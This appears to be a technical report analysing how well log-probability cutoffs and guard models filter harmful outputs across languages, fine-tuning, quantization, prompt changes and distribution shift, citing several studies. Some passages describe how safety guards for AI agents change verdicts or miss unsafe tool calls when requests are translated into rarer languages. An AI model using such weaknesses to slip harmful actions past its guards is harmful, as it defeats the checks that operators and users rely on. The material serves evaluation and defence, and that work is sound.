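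The score still carries a lot of information in Japanese. If the operator had reached 10% harm by withholding outputs at random, only about 3% of requests would have ended in a beneficial substitution, compared with 13% under the cutoff. In Spanish, the figures are 33% and 61%. The Japanese filter does worse because so many of the outputs are harmful before filtering. Fine-tuned Llama in Japanese ranks its outputs about as well as Qwen does in Spanish, with AUCs of 0.845 and 0.850, but the Japanese cutoff has to remove 57 of 67 harmful outputs and the Spanish one only 9 of 19. An operator who compared these two systems by AUC would expect similar filters, but the Spanish one gives three times as much benefit.

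### What fine-tuning changes

With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the same filter gives these results:

| Language and model | Beneficial, no filter | Harmful, no filter | AUC | Beneficial at 10% harm | Harmful share at 10% harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen | 63% | 30% | 0.68 | 41% | 20% |
| English, Llama | 30% | 28% | 0.51 | 12% | 45% |
| Spanish, Qwen | 51% | 19% | 0.74 | 46% | 18% |
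| Spanish, Llama | 9% | 12% | 0.91 | 9% | 53% |
| Catalan, Qwen | 34% | 52% | 0.74 | 18% | 36% |
| Catalan, Llama | 15% | 52% | 0.61 | 3% | 77% |
| German, Qwen | 41% | 38% | 0.84 | 34% | 23% |
| German, Llama | 19% | 40% | 0.73 | 11% | 48% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 33% | 58% | 0.81 | 16% | 38% |
| Japanese, Llama | 16% | 64% | 0.75 | 4% | 71% |

Fine-tuning raised the AUC in seven of the ten comparisons and the beneficial rate under the cap in eight. The effect is clearest for Qwen in Catalan, where the unfiltered rates hardly changed, so almost all of the gain came from a better filtering score. To reach 10% harm, the filter had to withhold 16 of 34 beneficial outputs before fine-tuning and only 4 of 38 afterwards.

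The clearest exception is Qwen in German, where fine-tuning weakened the signal. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.72, and the beneficial rate under the cap fell by about half, from 34% to 16%.

Two of the Llama rows show why a single number is not enough to judge a filter. In English, the AUC of 0.51 is close to chance, and the filter leaves 12% benefit, compared with about 11% for random withholding. In Spanish, the AUC of 0.91 is the highest of all 20 systems, yet the filter is one of the worst. The model returned the original word for 79 of the 100 sentences, which left 9 beneficial and 12 harmful substitutions. The cutoff had to remove only two harmful substitutions to reach the target, and more than half of those remaining are harmful. With so few substitutions, the AUC is also very uncertain.

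Hayakawa and colleagues describe a trade-off in which fine-tuning increases both benefit and harm, except in German and Japanese. The rates in the two tables don't fit that description well. Harm rose in all four German and Japanese comparisons, but in only one of the other six (Llama in Spanish). Fine-tuning changes the raw harmful rate as well as the score, which is one reason to label new outputs after fine-tuning.

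### What gets past the cutoff

The filter works best on invented words. Fine-tuned Llama replaced the Catalan "brutalment" (brutally) with "mal" followed by a long string of repeated "-ament" endings. This replacement scored higher than only 8% of the model's outputs, and the made-up German word "grundstehender" scored at the 9th percentile. A cutoff removes words like these while losing few good outputs.

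Grammar errors are harder to catch. In German and Japanese, they scored higher on average than outputs as a whole for all four fine-tuned systems. For Qwen in Japanese, the average score was −3.02 for grammar errors, −3.70 for changes of meaning and −4.02 for gibberish, compared with −3.34 for all outputs. In one example, the model wrote the stem of the Japanese verb for "use" without its ending. That fragment scored at the 76th percentile, so a cutoff that removes it also withholds about three-quarters of the model's outputs. The 10% cap on this system is about that strict, which helps explain why so little benefit remains.

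Hayakawa and colleagues suspect that small models don't learn fine points of grammar in languages where words have many forms. Their teacher model, Gemma, gave grammar errors below-average scores in German and Japanese, although it made only 7 in German and 10 in Japanese. German capitalization also causes errors. Nouns start with a capital, so a model that begins its answer with one is likely to produce a noun even if the sentence needs an adjective, and it can't go back to change the letter. The researchers suggest training on grammar errors as negative examples. A separate grammar check might be simpler for an operator who can't retrain the model.

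The Spanish example is worse than a grammar error, which a reader may notice. The sentence warns that someone who regularly has a negative cash flow has a budget that is "desequilibrado" (unbalanced). Llama replaced the word with "equilibrado" (balanced) in both settings. After fine-tuning, this substitution was at the 77th percentile. The cap for that system can withhold at most 40 of its 100 outputs (6 beneficial, 11 harmful and up to 23 unchanged), so "equilibrado" passes easily. The model probably finds the word likely because it is common, grammatical and closely related to the original, even though it reverses the meaning.

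The filter also removes good words. For the same sentence, Gemma proposed "desbalanceado", which means the same as the original and had also been suggested by a human contributor, but it was only at the 5th percentile of Gemma's scores. Hayakawa and colleagues kept only the more probable half of Gemma's substitutions for training, so they presumably discarded many good answers like it.

### Would one cutoff work in another language?

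Hayakawa and colleagues evaluated each combination of language, model and setting with its own cutoff, and did not test whether a cutoff set for one combination works for another. What follows about transfer is an educated guess based on the average scores they report, which don't show how widely the individual scores spread.

| Average score of all outputs | English | Spanish | Catalan | German | Japanese |
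|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, five examples | −1.62 | −1.57 | −1.68 | −1.59 | −2.27 |
| Qwen, five examples | −1.88 | −2.13 | −3.59 | −2.75 | −4.13 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | −1.30 | −2.06 | −4.43 | −3.67 | −3.34 |
| Llama, five examples | −1.81 | −1.24 | −2.87 | −3.14 | −4.20 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | −1.16 | −1.86 | −2.88 | −3.65 | −3.36 |

With fine-tuned Qwen, the four kinds of harmful English output have average scores between −1.41 and −2.03, while the average Catalan output scores −4.43. Harmful English words therefore typically score far above ordinary Catalan ones.

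That comparison is slightly unfair because half of the Catalan outputs are harmful and pull the average down. Based on the averages for each kind of harm, harmful Catalan outputs score about −5.7, which leaves an average of about −3.2 for the beneficial and unchanged ones together. These figures are approximate because an output with several faults counts under each. Even after this correction, a typical harmless word in Catalan scores well below a typical harmful word in English.

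Moving the cutoff would therefore fail in a different way in each direction:

- *From Catalan to English.* The Catalan cutoff withholds about half of the outputs, so it probably lies somewhere between −4 and −5. Few English outputs score that low. Nearly everything would pass, and the overall harmful rate would go back up towards the unfiltered 27%.
- *From English to Catalan.* The English cutoff has to remove 17 of 27 harmful outputs, so it is probably above their average of about −1.6. Most Catalan outputs would fall below it, good and bad alike. Catalan readers would be safe, but they would hardly ever see a simpler word.

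The filter relies on small differences in score. In English, fine-tuned Qwen scores changes of meaning only 0.32 below its average output. The shift between English and Catalan is 3.13, about ten times as large.

Part of the shift comes from tokenization, since a sum falls with every extra token. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, ran the Qwen2.5 tokenizer on 1,997 news sentences translated into many languages. It needed 26.6 tokens for the average English sentence, 41.0 for the German one, and 38.4 for both the Spanish and the Japanese. But fine-tuned Qwen averages −2.06 in Spanish and −3.34 in Japanese, so the token count can't be the whole explanation. (Counts per sentence are also only a rough guide to counts per word.)

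The same is true of Llama. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English? (2025)* used the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, a close relative of Llama 3.2, to count the tokens in 75 selected words in each of several languages. English words averaged 1.39 tokens and German words 2.12. With the end marker included, a German word would have about 1.3 times as many tokens as an English one. But fine-tuned Llama's average score is about three times as far below zero in German as in English, so dividing by length would remove only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest presumably reflects the model's greater uncertainty about which word to produce in German.

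Official language support is not a reliable guide either. The model card for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B lists English, Spanish and German as supported, but not Catalan or Japanese. After fine-tuning, the model kept 36% benefit under the cap in Catalan but only 16% in German.

Gemma's averages are much steadier, lying within about 0.1 of each other in four of the languages, and only Japanese differs more. A cutoff might therefore transfer better in a larger model, but this is untested because Hayakawa and colleagues ran the filter only on the small models. Gemma's harmful and harmless words also score close together. In English, its changes of meaning average 0.26 below its outputs as a whole, so even a small shift could matter.

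### Another model or another setting

Whether a cutoff is likely to transfer between the two fine-tuned models depends on the language. Their averages differ by 0.14 in English and by only about 0.02 in German and Japanese, so a cutoff chosen for one might work for the other. In Catalan, they differ by 1.55. Llama's changes of meaning in Catalan average −3.01 and its grammar errors −3.26, both well above the average for Qwen's output, so a cutoff chosen for Qwen would probably let most of them through.

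Fine-tuning also shifts the average score, which for both models rises in English and Japanese but falls in German. An operator who kept the old cutoff would get a more lenient filter in English and a stricter one in German, so no single correction would work for every language.

Some of these shifts occur because the model writes different text. With five examples, Llama mostly copied the original Spanish word, and copying is easy to predict, which probably keeps the average high at −1.24. But scores also shift within a single type of error. The score for Llama's changes of meaning in Spanish fell from −1.57 to −2.72 with fine-tuning.

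A new cutoff can correct a shift in the average score, but it can't correct a poor ranking. In an English sentence about different styles of editing, both Gemma and Qwen with five examples replaced "editing" with "writing", which changes the meaning. The word was at the 4th percentile of Gemma's scores and the 92nd of Qwen's. Percentiles already adjust for each model's scale, so no cutoff for Qwen could remove this substitution without also withholding nearly everything else. One example is too little to tell how often this happens, but the AUCs of 0.51 to 0.91 in the two tables also show that the quality of the ranking varies from system to system.

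### How firm the numbers are

Each figure comes from 100 sentences. If an operator fixes a cutoff in advance and finds 10 harmful releases in 100 requests, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 5% to 18%. This result would fail under both conformal risk control and the Clopper–Pearson bound. The beneficial rates are just as uncertain: the 61% in Spanish could be from about 51% to 71%, and the 13% in Japanese from about 7% to 21%. The difference between these two systems is large enough to be reliable, but 100 sentences are too few to rank systems that are only a few points apart.

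Hayakawa and colleagues also appear to have chosen each cutoff and measured its results on the same outputs. If so, the 10% is true by construction, and only new data could test it. The resulting bias in the harmful rate is small, and sampling error is a larger concern. The expected rate at such a cutoff is at most 11/101, or 10.9%, by the counting argument behind conformal risk control.

Only one person labeled each language, so we can't tell how far a second annotator would have agreed, or whether the German annotator was stricter than the Spanish one. The Catalan annotator was an advanced but non-native speaker. The standard for grammar also seems to vary. The guide accepts "sophisticated" for "ingenious" even though it produces "an sophisticated", while the German annotator marked "grundlegende" as harmful because the sentence needed "grundlegender". If many German errors are this small,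 the German results look worse than they would under the English standard.

The choice of test sentences probably has the opposite effect. Hayakawa and colleagues removed every item for which the most common human suggestion was to keep the original word, including 41% of the Catalan items. In real use, a reading aid will have to process many words that have no simpler equivalent. A model that replaces them is likely to cause harm more often than in this test, and the cutoff would then let through more than 10%.

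Running the model on a phone adds another uncertainty, because developers usually store its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Hayakawa and colleagues saw only negligible changes in performance from this compression, but they warn that small models are more sensitive to it and that other compression schemes might behave differently. A model can keep choosing the same words while their probabilities shift, so an operator should set the cutoff on scores from the compressed version that readers will use.

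## When the model, its prompt or the language changes

Routine changes to a model, such as compressing it to run on a phone, can shift its log-probabilities while leaving most of its behaviour intact. Fine-tuning, preference training and a new sampling temperature also shift them, each differently, so no single adjustment to the cutoff corrects for all of these changes.

### How changes to the model move the score

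Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example outputs. Text that resembles the examples tends to score higher, and other text has to score lower, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. The model also starts writing different text. The average score can therefore rise or fall. In the reading-aid tests, it rose in English and fell in German.

Preference training raises the probability of replies that people approve of. Ideally, according to the formula that Tan and colleagues start from, it adds $r/\beta-\log Z$ to a reply's log-probability, where $r$ is the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and two replies to the same request differ in reward by 0.5, training raises the log-probability of the better-rewarded reply by 5 relative to the other, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 150. This helps a filter if the reward penalises harm, because harmful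 replies become less likely relative to harmless ones. A reward that mostly reflects fluency or politeness could have the opposite effect. $Z$ also differs between requests, so two replies with equal rewards can shift by different amounts, and moving the cutoff by a constant can't correct for this.

In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

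Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The rounding adds a small error to each token's log-probability. If the errors average −0.02 per token, the average log-probability of a 200-token reply falls by 0.02, but the sum falls by 4. Small, systematic errors therefore affect a cutoff on the sum much more than a cutoff on the average, especially for long replies.

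Temperature changes the probabilities by a known formula. At temperature $T$, a token $v$ with original probability $p(v)$ gets

$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}.$$

Changing the temperature keeps the order of tokens within a single choice, but it can change the order of outputs from different requests. Suppose output A is one token with probability 0.5, and its only rival also has 0.5. Output B is one token with probability 0.45, and its 55 rivals have 0.01 each. At a temperature of 1, A scores −0.69 and B scores −0.80. At 0.5, A still scores −0.69, but B rises to −0.03 because its rivals lose nearly all their probability. If B is the harmful output, a filter that blocks low scores can no longer block B and pass A, whatever the cutoff.

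Changing the sampling temperature may change how text is scored, depending on whether the software reports probabilities from before or after the temperature adjustment. If it reports the original probabilities, the scoring rule stays the same, but a higher temperature makes the model choose improbable tokens more often, so an old cutoff will withhold more of its output.

### Quantized models with new cutoffs

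Salem and colleagues tested their certified cutoffs on quantized models. As before, the harm is a wrong answer to a multiple-choice science question, and the target is at most 10% errors among the questions answered. They chose a new cutoff for each version of each model:

| Model | Bits per weight | Accuracy with no filter | Coverage | Average errors among answers | Splits with more than 10% errors |
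|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 87.4% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 7.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 84.6% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.4% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 81.8% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 79.3% | 61.8% | 6.5% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 77.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 | 76.0% | 20.7% | 4.5% | 11% |
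| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 74.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 15% |

Average errors stayed below 10% in every row. But none of these runs applies a 16-bit cutoff to an 8-bit or 4-bit model, so they don't show what happens without recalibration. Salem and colleagues recommend setting a new cutoff whenever the precision changes.

Gemma's coverage fell from 29% to 6%. They suggest that 4-bit rounding made Gemma less certain and pushed more questions past the cutoff. That could explain the drop if they had kept the old cutoff, but they set a new one for each version from percentiles of its own scores. If rounding had only lowered every score by the same amount, the cutoff would have moved with the scores and coverage would have stayed at 29%. Gemma must therefore have made more mistakes, its scores must have separated mistakes from correct answers less well, or both.

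Gemma's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, only slightly more than Llama's 3.1, while Llama lost just 8 points of coverage. At 6% coverage, Gemma answered only about 34 of the 586 questions in each test half. Even an error-free sample needs 29 answers to certify a 10% error limit with 95% confidence, so in many splits probably no cutoff passed. Gemma's 15% miss rate is also hard to interpret with so few answers, since four errors in 34 are enough to exceed the limit.

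Comparing versions of a model also takes many repetitions. When Salem and colleagues used only 50 random splits, the 8-bit Llama model seemed to miss its target in 24% of them, compared with 8% for the 16-bit version and 6% for the 4-bit one. With 500 splits, the three rates were about the same.

### An unchanged cutoff under a new prompt

Salem and colleagues tested whether a cutoff still works when the prompt changes. They calibrated the cutoff for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, then kept it fixed while asking the model the same kind of science questions in formal academic language or with an instruction to reason step by step.

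| Prompt | Coverage, old cutoff | Errors among answers, old cutoff | Coverage, new cutoff | Errors among answers, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning | 67.4% | 20.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |

Formal wording had little effect, and recalibrating the cutoff for it changed nothing. With the reasoning prompt, the old cutoff let through twice the permitted share of errors. A new cutoff reduced errors to 6.7%, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions.

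Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to higher entropy. They say the model spreads its probability over several reasoning steps, so even its correct answers look less certain and the old cutoff becomes too lenient. But lower confidence makes a fixed cutoff stricter. If the prompt had only lowered the scores, the filter would have released fewer answers and kept the most confident ones, which are usually more accurate. Coverage did fall, yet the share of errors almost tripled.

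The reported figures indicate a different problem. Under the reasoning prompt, wrong answers that passed the filter made up about 13.7% of all questions (67.4% × 20.3%). Under the standard prompt, the model got only 12.6% of all questions wrong with no filter at all, so the reasoning prompt must have made the answers themselves worse. One possible cause is that the test measured the probabilities of the answer options when the prompt had led the model to begin an explanation.

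The scores still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. About 31% of the questions fell between the old cutoff and the new one, and roughly 36% of the answers there were wrong, compared with 6.7% above the new cutoff. Recalibration worked because the most confident answers were still fairly reliable, but it could not make the others more accurate, so coverage fell.

These results show that falling coverage doesn't prove that a filter is safe. An operator who monitored only the rate of withheld answers would have concluded that the filter had become more cautious. The test used one small model, one set of questions and three prompts, so it doesn't show that reasoning prompts are generally worse for a filter than formal ones.

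### When another model supplies the score

Sometimes an operator replaces the generating model but keeps the old scoring model, perhaps because the new provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Research on detecting machine-written text gives an idea of how much worse the filter might then perform. *When Less is More* (Han, Xu and Cai, 2026) measured how well log-likelihood separates text by language models from text by people. The test included no harmful text, so it is only an analogy for a filter.

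The average AUC was 0.87 when each of five older models scored its own text, and 0.71 when GPT-2-XL scored the text of all five. The loss, which a new cutoff can't recover, ranged from 0.11 for GPT-J to 0.22 for BLOOM-7.1B.

The best version of a score can also depend on the generating model. Han and colleagues tried a score that takes the information in each token, subtracts the entropy at that position, and averages the differences. With GPT-2-XL as the scoring model, they then ignored the half of the tokens at positions where the ten most likely candidates held the largest share of the probability. Ignoring these tokens raised the average AUC for the five older models from 0.85 to 0.93, but lowered the AUC for GPT-4o text from 0.88 to 0.84. An operator who installs a new generating model should therefore compare scores again before choosing a cutoff.

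### Learning a common scale for several models

A cutoff could transfer between models if the score meant the same thing for each of them, such as a 10% chance that the reply will turn out unsafe. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guard model to estimate this chance from the first few tokens of a reply. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model under protection writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply.
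2. It continues from that point 16 separate times, writing up to 512 tokens each time.
3. A judge model called CalibEval labels each continuation safe or unsafe. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the estimated risk is 0.25.
4. ProbGuard receives the request and, for each opening position, the 50 most probable tokens with their probabilities.
5. Training adjusts ProbGuard so that its prediction matches the estimated risk.

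Different models split text into different tokens, so ProbGuard needs a common representation. It converts each candidate token into text, splits that text with its own tokenizer, and averages the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model). If $\mathbf e_{ij}$ is the result for candidate $j$ at position $i$, and $\bar p_{ij}$ is the candidate's probability after rescaling the top 50 to add up to one, the input for that position is

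$$\mathbf z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50}\bar p_{ij}\,\mathbf e_{ij}.$$

The 16 continuations are needed only for training and evaluation. In use, ProbGuard predicts from the opening alone, but it must still run as a second model.

Huang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, with 1,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error after ten tokens, measured against the risk estimated from the continuations.

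| Generating model | PKU | WildGuard | SEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.8% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

ProbGuard's calibration error averages 3.7%, compared with 13.1% for Qwen3Guard-stream, a guard model that monitors replies as they appear and had the best average of the alternatives. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted and estimated risk, was 0.029 for ProbGuard and 0.142 for Qwen3Guard-stream. Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard was the best calibrated in all nine combinations, but another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower calibration error on Llama3-8B with SEval, at 9.4%.

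These results favour ProbGuard partly because Huang and colleagues trained it to predict CalibEval's verdicts on future text, then scored every method against those verdicts. The other guards had no such training. CalibEval agreed with the labels in the PKU dataset 94.3% of the time, so agreeing with CalibEval is not quite the same as agreeing with people.

The targets also contain sampling noise. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, risks estimated from 16 continuations differed from those estimated from 128 by a root-mean-square error of 0.071, which is a mean squared error of 0.005. ProbGuard's Brier score in the same setting was 0.014, so perhaps a third of its apparent error comes from noise in the targets.

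The contribution of the token probabilities is less clear. A version of ProbGuard that used only the chosen tokens had Brier scores of 0.016, 0.029 and 0.006 for Qwen, Llama and Gemma on PKU, compared with 0.014, 0.023 and 0.004 for the full version. Adding the probabilities reduced the Brier scores by 11–22% but slightly increased calibration error for Qwen and Gemma. Most of ProbGuard's predictive power seems to come from the request and the opening words.

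Huang and colleagues used the same three models to build the calibration targets and to evaluate the guard, so the main results don't show how well it would work on a new model family. Another comparison, on PKU, mentions "Qwen3-8B training", which might mean that the guard was trained only on Qwen's outputs. But they also built ProbGuard from Qwen3-8B, so the phrase may refer to that. Either way, an operator with a fourth model would still need labelled outputs from it. Even among the three tested models, the largest calibration error is 9.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10% total risk an operator might want to permit.

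### How language moves the score

Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text that is usually mostly English. A common English word often gets its own token, while a word in a language less common in that text may need several. This difference alone can change the result of a cutoff on the average log-probability per token. Suppose an English word and an Amharic word each have a total probability of 0.10, but the English word is one token and the Amharic word is four. Their averages are −2.30 and −0.58, so a cutoff of −1 would withhold only the English word.

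Scores also depend on how much training data the model had in each language. A model that has seen little text in a language often spreads its probability over more words, so even good sentences score low. It may also make different mistakes in that language, some of which may score high. Length correction can reduce the effect of tokenization but not that of scarce data, as the large gap between English and German in the reading-aid tests suggests.

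A score can rank text equally well in two languages that need different cutoffs. Suppose harmless outputs score around −0.5 and harmful ones around −1.2 in one language, but around −1.4 and −2.1 in another. The ranking is perfect within each language, but a cutoff of −0.9 works only in the first and withholds everything in the second. If the operator pools equal numbers of outputs from both languages, the AUC drops from 1.0 to 0.75, because harmless outputs in the second language score below harmful ones in the first. A pooled AUC well below the separate ones suggests that the languages need different cutoffs.

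### Finding invented translations

The best evidence on ranking across languages comes from machine translation, where the harm is a hallucination, a translation detached from its source. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German–English model and ran it on about 1.3 million sentences not used in training. Professional translators reviewed 3,415 of the translations, most of them flagged by at least one detection method, and found 294 hallucinations.

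The average log-probability detected hallucinations better than the other methods that need no human translation for comparison. It did about as well as COMET, a quality-scoring model that does need one, and much better than COMET-QE, a related model that doesn't. Withholding a translation only when both COMET-QE and log-probability flagged it would have missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability alone found. But in a sample of 200 translations that log-probability flagged, a third were correct.

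In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) measured the same score on the German data and two more language pairs. The table separates the German results by type of hallucination. "Fully detached" means the translation has nothing to do with the source, and "strongly detached" means it keeps a small part of the source's content. The last column shows how often a cutoff strict enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations also flags translations that aren't hallucinations.

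| Translations | Hallucinations | AUC | Other translations withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | all types | 0.83 | 59% |
| German–English | fully detached | 0.96 | 5% |
| German–English | strongly detached | 0.80 | 65% |
| German–English | repetitive | 0.71 | 73% |
| Romanian–English | almost all fully detached | 0.92 | 16% |
| Nepali–English | almost all repetitive | 0.26 | 99.9% |

The German false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the dataset consists largely of translations that already looked suspicious. The Romanian and Nepali labels are indirect because they come from quality ratings. A translation counted as a hallucination if at least two of three people gave it the lowest possible rating.

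For Nepali, the score ranks hallucinations *above* most other translations, so recalibrating the cutoff can't fix the filter. With only 30 hallucinations, the AUC is imprecise, but a value this low is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is consistent with the high likelihood of repetition loops in ordinary text generation, but the type of error can't be the whole explanation, since repetitive German translations still scored lower than other text on average.

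*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 translation directions with one multilingual model, NLLB-200. It paired English, in both directions, with five languages that have plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). It also paired Spanish with Yoruba in both directions, a pair for which the model had no direct training examples. Professional translators marked hallucinations and omissions (source content missing from the translation).

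A hallucination detector that outperforms another in one language pair can be nearly useless in others. On the German data, the optimal-transport detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention to the source, had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for average log-probability. Across all directions, it averaged only 0.53, while log-probability averaged 0.79 and was the most stable of the earlier detectors. (Dale and colleagues extend the AUC to several levels of severity, but it has the same basic meaning.)

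Log-probability was much worse at detecting omissions, with an average AUC of 0.56. A translation can leave something out and still be fluent, with every remaining word probable. The next table combines the results for both types of error.

| Detector | Directions with much training data | Directions with little training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
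| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The other three detectors use a separate model to compare the source with the translation. LaBSE measures how similar their meanings are, and XNLI checks whether each implies the other. Both do worse on languages that were scarce in their training data. BLASER-QE estimates similarity from sentence representations that cover many languages. It beat log-probability in 16 of the 18 translation directions, tied in one, and lost by 0.83 to 0.84 in Chinese into English. For hallucinations alone, BLASER-QE performed about as well as the best other methods where training data was plentiful and better where it was scarce.

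Log-probability has similar average AUCs, 0.69 and 0.67, but its AUC varies widely between translation directions. It was 0.84 from Chinese into English but 0.59 from English into Chinese, and 0.81 from Manipuri into English but 0.56 from English into Manipuri. Each direction has fewer than 200 labelled translations, so small differences mean little, but these are large. An operator should test each direction separately, even within one language pair.

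Dale and colleagues also computed every AUC within a single translation direction, so their results can show that the ranking holds up fairly well, but they do not test a cutoff shared across directions. Even within one direction, a cutoff can fail on unusual inputs. In their English–Spanish examples, the correct translation of the one-word text "Kemet." scored −2.76, lower than the −2.58 for "Hasta luego, amigo", a translation of "Bye" with an invented addition.

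An operator entering a new language may find too few natural errors to calibrate on and make some instead. Dale and colleagues created artificial hallucinations by weakening a translation model's attention to the source text. On these, log-probability had an AUC of 0.72, while ALTI, which measures how much the source contributes to each translated word, had 0.83. On natural hallucinations, log-probability did better, with 0.79 to ALTI's 0.74. Calibrating on artificial errors could therefore lead an operator to choose the wrong score as well as the wrong cutoff.

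### Guard models in other languages

Guard models classify content directly, but their classifications can also depend on language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested guards for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Before each call, the guard classifies the call as safe or unsafe based on the user's request and the agent's history. The study treats unsafe calls as the harm and takes its labels from an existing benchmark.

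One study translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept the 1,220 tool calls, their histories and their labels the same. False alarms or recall changed significantly in 39 of the 77 combinations of guard and language. With 95% intervals and two measures per combination, chance alone would produce about seven or eight such combinations.

The direction of the change tended to depend on the size of the guard:

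- Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly raised more false alarms. For Nemotron 3.5 30B, the false-alarm rate rose by 4.7 percentage points in German and 5.0 in Amharic.
- Every significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B lost 3.1 points in German and 7.4 in Amharic.
- Frontier models shifted by about one point at most.

Translating requests into rarer languages changed more verdicts. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, translating into French changed 1.5% more verdicts than a meaningless change in spacing did, and translating into Amharic changed 4.4% more. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it. A guard can also fail severely on one request even when the average change is small. After one request was translated into Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the associated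 calls to 92%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts did not change. They also stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request. The model was judging the calls without using the request, so this test provides little evidence of how well it reads Swahili.

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, report much smaller differences between languages. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe in English and ten Indian languages. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that are flagged). For prompts, F1 was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 across the Indian languages; for replies, it was 0.894 and 0.884.

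Training on these languages probably explains part of this stability. On six Indian languages absent from training, F1 for prompts ranged from 0.84 in Nepali to 0.75 in Konkani. Bramhecha and colleagues describe the loss as about 4–8%, but Konkani's score is 0.13 below the average for the training languages.

The IndicGuard paper also cites almost equal average F1 for prompts and replies as evidence of a stable decision threshold, but guards that make different errors can have the same average F1. On 100 unsafe and 100 safe texts, a guard that catches 90 of the unsafe texts and wrongly flags 20 safe ones has an F1 of 0.85, averaged over the two classes. A guard that catches 80 and wrongly flags 10 has the same F1, although it misses twice as many unsafe texts. The evaluation also had no adjustable cutoff, because it used IndicGuard's verdicts in words and not the probabilities of those words.

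As a second piece of evidence for good calibration, Bramhecha and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of zero on XSTest, a set of 450 English prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming words. That rate may be based on a single prompt, because their percentages are consistent with a calculation that counted 449 of the prompts as unsafe and only one as safe.

The translated test data also limits the comparison between languages. Bramhecha and colleagues produced most of it by machine translation from English and Hindi, so a guard can do well on it and still struggle with the slang, spelling and mixed languages of real users. An operator setting a cutoff on a verdict token's probability for Tamil or Marathi text needs labelled examples that people wrote in that language.

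## When topics, difficulty or the share of harmful text change

A cutoff can miss its target even when the model, prompt and language stay the same, because users may start sending more dangerous requests, asking harder questions or raising subjects the model knows little about. An operator with newly labeled outputs can tell these changes apart by comparing pass rates, which are the fractions of harmful and of harmless outputs that score above the cutoff.

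- If only the amount of harmful text changes, both pass rates stay the same.
- If the mix of known groups changes, such as easy and hard questions, the overall pass rates can move, but the rates within each group stay the same.
- If the inputs are unfamiliar, the pass rates can change even within a group, because a given score no longer means what it meant during calibration.

Real changes often combine these. A new jailbreak, for example, can increase the number of harmful replies and also raise their scores.

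### More harmful text with the same scores

Suppose a filter passes 80% of harmless outputs and 20% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens when harmful text becomes more common and nothing else changes.

| Harmful before filtering | Coverage | Overall harmful rate | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 74% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 56% | 8% | 14.3% |
| 70% | 38% | 14% | 36.8% |

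From the second row to the third, the overall harmful rate rises fourfold, as does the amount of harmful text. The harmful share rises more than fivefold because the filter also releases fewer harmless outputs. The AUC doesn't depend on how common harmful text is, so an operator who checks only the AUC will miss the change.

The harmful share is easiest to follow as odds. If $\pi$ is the fraction of outputs that are harmful before filtering, then

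$$\frac{\text{harmful released}}{\text{harmless released}}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

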